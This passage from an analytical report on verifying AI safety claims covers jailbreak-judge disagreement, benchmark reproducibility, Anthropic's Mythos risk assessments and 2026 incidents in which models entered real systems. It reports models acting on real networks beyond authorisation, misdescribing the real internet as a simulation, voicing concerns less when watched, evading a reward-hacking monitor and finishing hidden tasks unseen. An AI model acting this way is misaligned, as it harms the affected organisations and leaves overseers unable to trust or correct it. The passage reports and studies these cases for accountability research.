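The 96.0% in Nguyen and colleagues' test came from the judge that counts an answer as a successful attack if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. The 2.7% came from a language model that scored whether each answer was a refusal, how specific it was and how convincing it was. A third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave 62.7%. When the researchers reviewed 50 of the answers from one model, they found that 31 merely restated the request, without refusing it or giving harmful information.

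Neither judge was consistently stricter, so an outsider can't correct for the difference with a fixed adjustment. On another kind of attack, the classifier counted no successes in 150 cases, and the language model counted 56. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for the answers, so they couldn't say which judge made more mistakes overall.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested six automated judges on two datasets that humans had labelled. JADES agreed most closely with the human labels, and two older judges, StrongREJECT and HarmBench's, also did consistently well. An outsider can use this ranking to choose a judge for a new test, but re-running an old result still requires the judge that the developer used.

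Even an accurate judge can make two equally safe models look different. The rate that a judge reports is, on average,

```
(share of harmful answers it catches × true rate)
+ (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))
```

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each give harmful answers half the time, and a judge that labels 80% of each model's answers correctly. If the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the measured failure rate is 46%. If it catches 90% of the second model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%. Outsiders can't detect that this difference is false if the developer publishes only the judge's overall accuracy.

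The choice of judge can change which of two models looks safer. In one set of results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Harmless requests are a simple way to test a judge. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tested its judge on answers to ordinary questions, where any "successful jailbreak" had to be a mistake, and the judge reported one 61% to 70% of the time. It was detecting whether the model had answered at all, so the paper published no attack success rate. Harmless requests also expose a model that refuses everything, which would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. The paper adds that a broken test reports "no attack succeeded" by default, and that this result doesn't prompt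 anyone to look for a bug.

If the developer has saved the model's answers, an outsider can label them again with a different judge, without access to the model. This takes little effort and separates disagreement about the labels from changes in the model's behaviour.

### Different answers at temperature zero

An outsider with the same prompts, judge and model as the developer may still get different answers from the model, because it normally picks each token at random from a range of likely ones. In practice, the answers still vary when the temperature is set to zero, even though the model then always picks the token with the highest score and should give the same answer each time.

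Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation to other people's requests. A busier server processes more requests in one batch, and the batch size affects rounding in the model's calculations. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the answer can change too.

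Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". After the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the modified software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

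The Feynman question was unrelated to safety, and most of the 80 answers may have differed only in wording, but refusals vary too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, in tests of models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the decision to refuse or comply changed between runs for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. A single answer matched the verdict from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends sampling at least three answers per request.

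An outsider who queries a model through a company's servers can't control the server load, so they shouldn't expect to match the published refusal rate exactly. A better check is to run the whole test several times and see whether the published rate falls within the spread of results. For a fair comparison, the developer has to publish the results of its own repeated runs.

### The Llama 4 that Meta did not release

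An outsider may also test the wrong model without knowing it. When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it reported that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one people could download.

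According to Interconnects' *Llama 4*, many people commented that the model behaved very differently on LMArena than elsewhere, even with the system prompt that Meta recommended. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of its head-to-head comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as longer, with more formatting and often emoticons.

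In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. LMArena changed its policies and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. That version ranked around 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

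A published refusal rate may not describe the model that was released. A developer could test a cautious checkpoint and release a more helpful one, or test a model behind filters and then publish the weights without them. Outsiders who re-ran the test on the released model would get a lower refusal rate and might blame their prompts or their judge. If the developer published a SHA-256 fingerprint of the tested weights file with the score, outsiders could check that the released file was the same one. They can't do this when the developer keeps the weights private.

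The Llama 4 dispute ended quickly because LMArena had kept its records and could run the released model under the same conditions. When a developer runs its own safety test, there is often no outside party that has the records and can repeat the test.

### What zero failures in 300 trials establishes

Suppose a developer reports that a model refused all 300 harmful requests in a test. If the trials are independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials, as with the digit reader's random test. Here the bound is 1%, so the model could still answer as many as 10,000 out of a million such requests. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

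Even the 1% bound depends on how the developer ran the test. If the 300 trials were 30 requests sent ten times each, they provide much less evidence about requests outside the test. The model may fail on some requests every time and on others never, in which case only the 30 different requests count and the bound is nearly 10%. If the judge misses one harmful answer in five, the bound for 300 independent requests rises from 1% to about 1.2%. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use, which may not be true of a model that recognises tests.

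The bound doesn't cover an adversary either, because an adversary, like the prescription forger, can look for an input that fails. If ten out of 10,000 ways of wording a request get a harmful answer, the failure rate for a randomly chosen wording is 0.1%, and a test of 300 random wordings has a 74% chance of finding no failures. But someone who finds one of the ten can succeed every time by reusing it, and can share it with others.

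An adversary with no skill can keep trying. The test could not rule out a failure rate of 1% per attempt, and at that rate somebody who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Skilled attackers do better because they learn from each refusal, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that the formula for independent attempts may not apply to them.

A developer can still make a useful claim about adversaries by stating who attacked the model, what access they had and how many attempts they made. An outsider can then repeat the attack under the same limits or looser ones. But as with the privacy audits, a better attack might succeed where these failed.

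### Attempts to reproduce published rates

The best evidence on whether outsiders can reproduce attack success rates comes from *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which used AI agents to re-run 30 published attacks. The study matched each paper's model and settings, and used the same judge where possible. Official code existed for 22 of the attacks, and the agents worked from the paper alone for the other eight.

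The new rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but individual differences ranged from 16 points below to 20 above, and the typical gap was 5.7 points. The near-zero average is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. When a new rate was more than ten points too low, Fang and colleagues had an agent revise the code, and they kept the revision if the rate was at least as high as before. They had no such step for rates that were too high.

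A typical gap of 5.7 points under matched conditions is still a useful yardstick. If a developer reports a 94% refusal rate and an outsider gets 88%, a re-run done in good faith might produce about that difference. If the outsider drew new prompts, chance alone could account for a gap of this size, because with 100 prompts and a true rate of 90%, the measured rate will usually fall between 84% and 96%.

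Few published results come with enough detail for a matched re-run. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 AI models, from tests of all kinds, not just safety. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, test and metric in these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed for a re-run, and 93.9% lacked the temperature. Some of the missing settings may be in papers or code outside the collection, but the researchers checked only for a bare minimum and didn't look for random seeds or hardware.

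For 180 pairs of model and test that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. Independent reporting was more common for safety tests than for most other kinds, but across all tests, 98.2% of the pairs had a result from only one party. Where Reuel and colleagues could compare scores from several organisations, the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold in 52% of comparisons.

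### Reporting standards

One remedy is the checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers reports on tests of whether a model knows enough to help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. Among other things, a report should state the exact model version, the active safeguards, how the testers prompted the model, who or what graded the answers, whether anybody compared an automated grader with human graders, and the number of runs. Developers may leave out dangerous details if they show them to an independent party and publish that party's statement. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard assesses the reporting, not the quality of the test.

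In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predated the standard. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion fully or in part. No report met any of the other seven. None gave an example test question, a full account of how the testers had prompted the model, or a concrete result that would have proved its conclusions wrong.

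The study also gives an example of how such details can change a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of practical virology knowledge when asked to pick one correct answer from a list. The test's creators later used the harder format they recommend, in which a model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1 in this area.

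Government bodies are working on broader guidance. In early 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft about automated tests of language models, in which it noted that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". Refusal rates have received less attention. STREAM's first version does not cover adversarial testing, and the best-practice document issued in July by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes refusal testing. A developer could follow both documents and still publish a refusal rate without naming the judge.

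## A laboratory's own safety findings: Claude Mythos Preview and the 2026 test incidents

To decide whether a model is safe enough to use, a company must combine many measurements, such as refusal rates, with judgements about how it trained the model and how well it can monitor it. Anthropic published two conclusions of this kind in 2026. In April it judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, posed a "very low" risk of contributing to serious harm through its own actions. In September it reported that its models had never tried to conceal the evidence when they entered real computer systems during tests. Outsiders can check much of what Anthropic published about the models' hacking skills, but much less of its reassurances about their behaviour.

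### What Anthropic published in April

Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at finding security flaws in software and writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Anthropic therefore gave it only to a limited group of partners, through Project Glasswing. On 7 April, Anthropic published three long documents about the model. The *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the model and its test results in general. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its hacking abilities. The *Alignment Risk Update* (Anthropic, 2026) considers whether the model might misuse its access to an organisation's systems on its own initiative, for instance by altering the results of safety research.

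The main safety guarantee, in the risk update, is that the overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic removed some passages from the public version because they could help people misuse AI or were commercially sensitive. Its technical employees could read the full text. It also promised the full text to some external reviewers, who would be asked whether the redactions were appropriate.

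| Item | What the public has for the "very low" claim | What limits a check |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model's name, and some account of how earlier versions behaved | Only selected partners can use the model |
| Specification | Six ways the model might cause harm, such as hiding backdoors in code | The verdict is a phrase, not a probability |
| Evidence | Summaries of tests, training records and internal use | The training data and some passages are secret |
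| Tool | The names of the tests, with scores | At least one important test is private |
| Environment | A description of Anthropic's monitoring and security | Both run inside the company |
| Assumptions | For example, that the worst kinds of misbehaviour would leave signs in the training data | Testing this requires the training data |
| Means | Full text for some reviewers | Anthropic decides who they are |

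### From 198 reviews to thousands of flaws

Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of security flaws of high or critical severity. This warning was the main reason for restricting the model. The researchers could describe very few of the flaws, because more than 99% of them were still unfixed and the details would have helped attackers.

Carlini and colleagues drew their evidence on severity from 198 reports that security contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the remaining findings followed the same pattern, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

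Tom's Hardware objected that Anthropic had extrapolated from 198 reviews to thousands of flaws. The number of reviews is less of a problem than how Anthropic chose which findings to have reviewed. It sent human reviewers the findings it considered most severe, so the sample probably wasn't random. Anthropic also hired the reviewers. A random sample of 198 would have been precise enough, putting the true rate of exact agreement between about 84% and 93%.

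Much more evidence has appeared since. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its disclosures, which showed these totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
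| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed. That rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic prioritises severe findings for review. "Confirmed" includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. "Acknowledged" means only that a maintainer replied. Patches are better evidence, because maintainers don't work for Anthropic and have little reason to fix a flaw that isn't there. However, patches take a long time to arrive.

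The dashboard is strong evidence that Claude models have found thousands of real flaws. It is weaker evidence for the April claim, because the totals cover several models and every level of severity.

### What the 181 exploits show

Carlini and colleagues also compared Mythos Preview with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, on known flaws in part of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. According to a footnote, the test left out some of the browser's defences.

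*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, traces the 181 to a chart in the system card. It puts the number of attempts at 250, five for each of 50 kinds of crash, which gives a success rate of 72.4%. The next chart in the card shows that the rate falls to 4.4% without the two most easily exploited bugs.

The blog overstates the problem when it calls this a total collapse of the finding. Anthropic says it gave both models the same experiment, and Opus 4.6 nearly always failed even with those two bugs available, so the newer model had clearly improved. But 181 exploits that mostly use the same two bugs are poor evidence of a broad ability, and someone who read only the technical post wouldn't have known about the two bugs. The blogger needed only Anthropic's documents to find this out, but re-running the experiment would have required access to the model.

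### What a hash can prove about a secret document

Carlini and colleagues published hashes for flaws they couldn't yet describe publicly. Their post lists 15, each computed from a document that describes a flaw or contains an exploit, using a standard method called SHA-3. Anthropic publishes the hash first and the document later, at most 135 days after it reports the flaw to the affected party. Anyone can then compute the document's hash and check that it matches the published one. Cryptographers call a hash used this way a commitment.

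If the hashes match, Anthropic had that exact document when it published the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to write a document afterwards that fits a published hash. Anthropic also couldn't have prepared two documents with the same hash and later revealed whichever suited it, since finding such a pair would take roughly 2^112 attempts.

Until Anthropic publishes the document, the hash proves almost nothing about what the company has. The files "could be empty", as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. Even a matching hash doesn't show that the flaw is serious or that the model found it without help, so someone still has to read the document and test the flaw on the affected version of the software.

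Commitments can also mislead if the publisher reveals only some of them. A person who commits to 100 predictions and reveals only the three that came true will look well informed. Carlini and colleagues guarded against this by promising to release every document on their list. The dashboard, which had 7,349 hashes by November, keeps withdrawn entries visible and labels them as such.

Anthropic takes each "date committed" on the dashboard from its own records, and says the date can be earlier than when it computed the hash or first listed it. An outsider who wants to prove when a hash existed therefore needs a copy of the page that someone other than Anthropic saved at the time.

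A developer could use the same method for a risk report by publishing a hash of the unredacted text. A regulator that obtained the text years later could then confirm that nobody had changed it since.

### Tracing the "very low" risk

The risk update estimates how likely the model is to attempt something harmful, and then how likely the attempt is to succeed despite Anthropic's monitoring and security. The first estimate depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic would have noticed if the model were coherently misaligned, meaning that it consistently pursued goals its developers didn't intend. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, challenged that claim, but thought that models at this level were unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway.

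Part of the evidence is a test of the monitor that watches the model during training. Anthropic gave the monitor known examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, and the monitor reliably caught about 90% of them. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite examples that the monitor had caught to make them harder to detect. When Mythos Preview had one try at each, the monitor still rated every example a severe issue. When it had up to 50 tries and could see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the examples escaped that rating. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistic because it doesn't train its models against this monitor.

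Three days after publication, Anthropic added a correction saying that it had tested one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. An outsider without access to the monitor could hardly have spotted that error.

Anthropic itself disclosed a more serious problem, a technical error that gave the software that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The safety argument relies partly on this reasoning, which the model writes out before it acts. Anthropic tries to keep training rewards from depending on it, because the model may otherwise learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. The same error affected two earlier models. Anthropic says it doesn't know how much the error changed the model's reasoning. To find out, an outsider would need the training records and probably a second model trained without the error.

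Outsiders are somewhat better placed to check how well the model can act in secret. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a hidden task alongside its official one without a monitor noticing. When reasoning at length, Mythos Preview succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Somebody with access to the model and its reasoning could try to repeat this test, but not a second one, Minimal-LinuxBench, which Anthropic hasn't published even though it believes that test is closer to how its staff use the model.

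### METR's reviews of earlier reports

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to material the public didn't have. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered a claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without the redactions. METR concluded that the publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public report marked the redactions accurately. Ordinary readers can't check either conclusion because they can't see the redacted text.

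A second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Opus 4.6. METR again had the unredacted report and found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places.

The third review was much more critical. In May 2026 METR examined how Anthropic had assessed the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. Anthropic's case included a survey about how people used the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the sample size, the questions and their framing, and noted that its earlier research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. Even after taking account of changes Anthropic planned to make, METR didn't think Anthropic's report adequately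 supported its conclusion.

The reviews also show how easily a reader who knows only that METR reviewed a report could apply its verdict to the wrong version. For both 2026 reports, METR received a revised version before the public release and expected the public version to be similar, though not necessarily identical in wording. It therefore published two versions of its Opus 4.6 review and did the same in May, each time with an appendix explaining the differences.

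None of these verdicts applies to Mythos Preview. The May review explicitly excludes that model because the report it examined made no claims about any model more capable than Opus 4.6.

### What outsiders learned from the model itself

Some outsiders tested Mythos Preview directly. Vishwarupe and colleagues list independent evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. METR tested an early version for a limited time in March. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. The 95% confidence interval was 8.5 to 55 hours, because METR had reached the limits of its test method. These evaluations mainly test ability, so they help assess how much damage the model could do, but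 not whether it would try to do any.

Even a test of ability shows only what a model can do under the conditions of the test. Suppose a tester asks a model to take over a simulated company network, and a setup error gives the model extra access at the start. Success would show that the model can take over the network with the extra access, but not that it could do so without it. Unless the tester disclosed the error, readers would overestimate the model, and another team that set up the network correctly might be unable to explain why the model scored lower.

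Anthropic's Glasswing partners, which included around 50 companies and the Pentagon, also had access to the model. Tech Brew reports that confidentiality agreements restricted what they could disclose until Anthropic relaxed the terms to let them share findings publicly. The partners had originally asked for these agreements. SV-COMP avoids this problem by requiring every tool's licence to let anyone publish their results.

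Even when outsiders report their findings, the developer's summary may not match them. One day after releasing the system card, Anthropic corrected its account of Eleos AI Research's findings to reflect the latest version of Eleos's report. It also removed a quotation from Opus 4.6 that it had attributed to Mythos Preview.

### The 2026 test incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to be simulations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In this first account, Anthropic wrote that Claude had not deliberately tried to escape its test environment in any of the cases. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that everything they reached was part of the exercise.

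Anthropic withdrew that interpretation on 9 September. Its new assessment covers four incidents, made up of seven test runs by four models. Anthropic now concludes that the models behaved recklessly and interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. To find out whether that was a reasonable mistake, Anthropic showed each piece of output the model had received, without the surrounding context, to other copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly said it was dealing with a real system in response to about 1% of them during the incident.

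### "Never attempted to conceal"

The September assessment is reassuring on one point, stating that Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions". This claim rests on transcripts of the model's reasoning and the commands it issued. If the model had deleted a log to hide what it did, the command should appear in the transcripts. A complete set of transcripts could therefore support the claim, as long as "conceal" refers to specific acts like this.

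Other results in the same assessment make a broader reading doubtful. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might cause real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time ordinarily, and 27% of the time when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model suppressed its concerns when communicating with people. The model also contradicted itself under further questioning, so at least one of its answers can't have been an honest report of what it believed.

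Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions, but for 44 of them its internal activity carried a signal that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the method that translates internal activity into text can produce false statements. It found no evidence that the model knew it was being misleading. The published claim rules out only the removal of evidence, and a model can leave all the evidence in place and still be less than candid about what it is doing.

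The claim also goes beyond what Anthropic had studied closely. The company's main analyses cover three of the four incidents. It found the fourth, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, much later and had made only a preliminary assessment of it.

The seven runs involved four models, one of which accounted for four runs, so they are too few to support a general claim about the models. Even in seven independent trials of one model, zero cases of concealment would be compatible with a true rate of up to 35%. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Deceiving a person counted as such an action, but the 82% figure doesn't show how often it happened. Anthropic adds that its automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

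The assessment also leaves out an incident that outsiders found. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, so a configuration error can't explain the incident. Anthropic said it would analyse the transcripts separately.

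### Who else has seen the logs

Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, the most serious of the seven. It allows outsiders to repeat some of the analysis:

| What Anthropic did | What it requires | Can an outsider repeat it for the published run? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the model's reasoning and actions | The transcript | Yes |
| Asked the model questions partway through | The transcript and the same model | Only with access to Mythos 5 |
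| Changed the evidence and let the model continue | The same, plus a simulation of the systems it contacts | Only with access to Mythos 5 |
| Examined the model's internal activity | The weights and specialised tools | No |

The model's reasoning can mislead readers of the transcript, as it misled one of Anthropic's own monitoring programs. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the situation as having no real stakes. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. An outsider who uses a language model to review the transcript should therefore run the review both with and without the reasoning.

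Readers can't tell from the published transcript whether there were other incidents. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. Infosecurity Magazine reported that this search missed the fourth incident. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR for an outside investigation that had not yet properly begun.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but a search that catches four out of four known cases could still miss about half of all cases. The four were also an easier test than incidents nobody has found, because Anthropic already knew about them. Anthropic was also searching for internet access and harm, not specifically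 for concealment.

METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. The agreement gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. METR can therefore look for evidence that Anthropic didn't select, rather than only read a finished report. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree.

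An earlier investigation at OpenAI had less time. After OpenAI's agents carried out a multi-day attack on the AI company Hugging Face, METR (2026) sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to work on site at OpenAI for six days in total. They focused mostly on one week in July. They state in their report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Such a statement tells readers whether missing text could have changed the verdict.

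CBS News reported in October that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for records about safety incidents and safeguards. Unlike METR, a regulator with subpoena power doesn't need a company's consent to obtain records. The Next Web reported that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

### Does more disclosure solve the problem?

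Vishwarupe and colleagues use Mythos Preview to illustrate "evidential inversion", their term for the most consequential safety claims coming with the least evidence that outsiders can check. They chose it because they consider its disclosure the most cooperative they could observe. But they object that important parts of the risk report are secret, the tests rely largely on Anthropic's own methods, and third parties can't reproduce the safety claims. They add that a transparency index gave AI companies an average of 40 out of 100 in 2025.

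The April documents fit this description well. A blogger could critique the Firefox result using public charts, and maintainers can confirm or reject individual flaws. Nobody outside the laboratory can similarly check the more important conclusion that the model is very unlikely to cause harm.

But secrecy is only part of the reason. A benchmark score can be reproduced by rerunning a procedure, whereas "very low" is a judgement that combines many kinds of evidence, and two experts with the same documents could reasonably disagree about it. In METR's May review, for example, the reviewers had access to non-public material and objected that Anthropic relied too heavily on the survey. Publishing more of the report would not have made the survey stronger. To check claims like this, outsiders need the steps of the argument so that they can test each one, and reviewers who are free to publish a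 negative verdict.

Anthropic's reasons for secrecy also differ in strength. It has a very good reason not to describe unpatched flaws, but one that lasts only until the disclosure period ends, and the hashes let outsiders hold it to its promise in the meantime. Commercial secrecy is harder to assess. Anthropic says it made every redaction in the risk update's passages on training and hidden reasoning to protect intellectual property. This is plausible, because training methods are valuable to competitors, but those are also the passages an outsider would most want to read after learning about the error in 8% of training episodes. Anthropic gives no date for publishing them, so everyone else has to rely on the reviewers it chooses.

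## What outside evaluators must be given: the EU Code of Practice and rival proposals

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports because Anthropic let it. The European Union has tried to make such access routine with a code of practice that lists what AI developers should give outside testers. The list is generous and includes a model's internal activity and a version with as few safeguards as possible. But developers have to supply much of it only "as appropriate", they can skip outside testing in two situations, and the public gets no more than a summary.

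### When the Code requires an outside evaluator

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has systemic risk. The chapter's chairs say they drafted it for about 5 to 15 companies, in a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signing the Code is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate that it complies with the AI Act, although following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

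Before releasing a model, signatories must assess at least four risks: that it helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that it enables large cyberattacks, that it manipulates people on a large scale, and that humans lose control of it. The company must run its own tests and also have qualified independent evaluators test the model. An evaluator counts as independent if it doesn't depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and the company doesn't control its conclusions.

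A company can skip the outside evaluation for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the company must know of no other difference that would raise the risk. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company training Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it has little more to do for those two.

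That makes sense for smaller versions of a tested model. But the reference can also be a model released before July 2025, when the Commission published the Code, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think it unsafe. A company could therefore exempt a new model by comparing it with an old one that no outsider had tested. The benchmark condition limits which models could be exempted this way, since a model that advances the frontier would not qualify.

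A company can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it looked early for qualified ones, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code doesn't specify how much to allow.

### What evaluators, the regulator and the public receive

Outside evaluators are entitled to the same kinds of resources as the company's own testers. These can include activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes an input), gradients (how small changes to the input or weights would change the output), logits (the model's raw scores for each possible next token) and the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The company should also provide the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. This is often a "helpful-only" model,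 which answers any request, so evaluators can test what it is able to do without being blocked by refusals.

The company sends a longer report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

| Item | Outside evaluator, before release | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The model, its least restricted version and, as appropriate, its internal activity | A description of the model and its versions | Whatever the company releases |
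| Specification | How the company intends the model to behave, including its system prompt | The same, plus the criteria for an acceptable risk | A summary of the criteria |
| Evidence | Relevant training data, test sets and earlier results | All relevant results, with at least five random samples from each test | A high-level description of the results |
| Tool | Nothing specific beyond the test sets | How the company ran and scored its tests | Nothing specific |
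| Environment | Nothing specific | Possibly the test code and computing environment, as one way to show that results are reproducible | Nothing specific |
| Assumptions | Nothing specific | How the company expects people to use the model, and what would undermine its conclusion | Nothing specific |
| Means | Computing power, engineering support and time, with at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests | Legal powers over the company | None |

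Five samples show what a test looks like but are too few to check its result. Even if all five answers looked harmless, up to 45% of the rest could still be harmful, at 95% confidence. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

What evaluators receive depends largely on the word "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this definition doesn't specify what to hand over. They match the three standards to black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively. They suggest that black-box access with minimal information might suit a minor update, grey-box access a significant jump in ability, and white-box access a step change. A company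 could cite the same definition to justify giving less.

The Code gives outside evaluators firmer rights after a model is released. The company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its published rules, and it may not delay their findings for more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases. The Code sets no limit on delays for tests before release, where existing confidentiality agreements apply.

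The company has to publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks, and it may remove commercially sensitive information. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* still considers this a significant improvement, because several companies had published no safety framework. But a summary that satisfies the Code could leave out the prompts, the judge and the number of runs, so nobody could repeat a test from it.

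### Enforcement in Europe and California

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect for new models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can request information, demand access to models and recall them. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

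The first major use of these powers may concern the test incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies, possibly that month. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could inspect the released models but might have no authority over the tests that prompted its questions.

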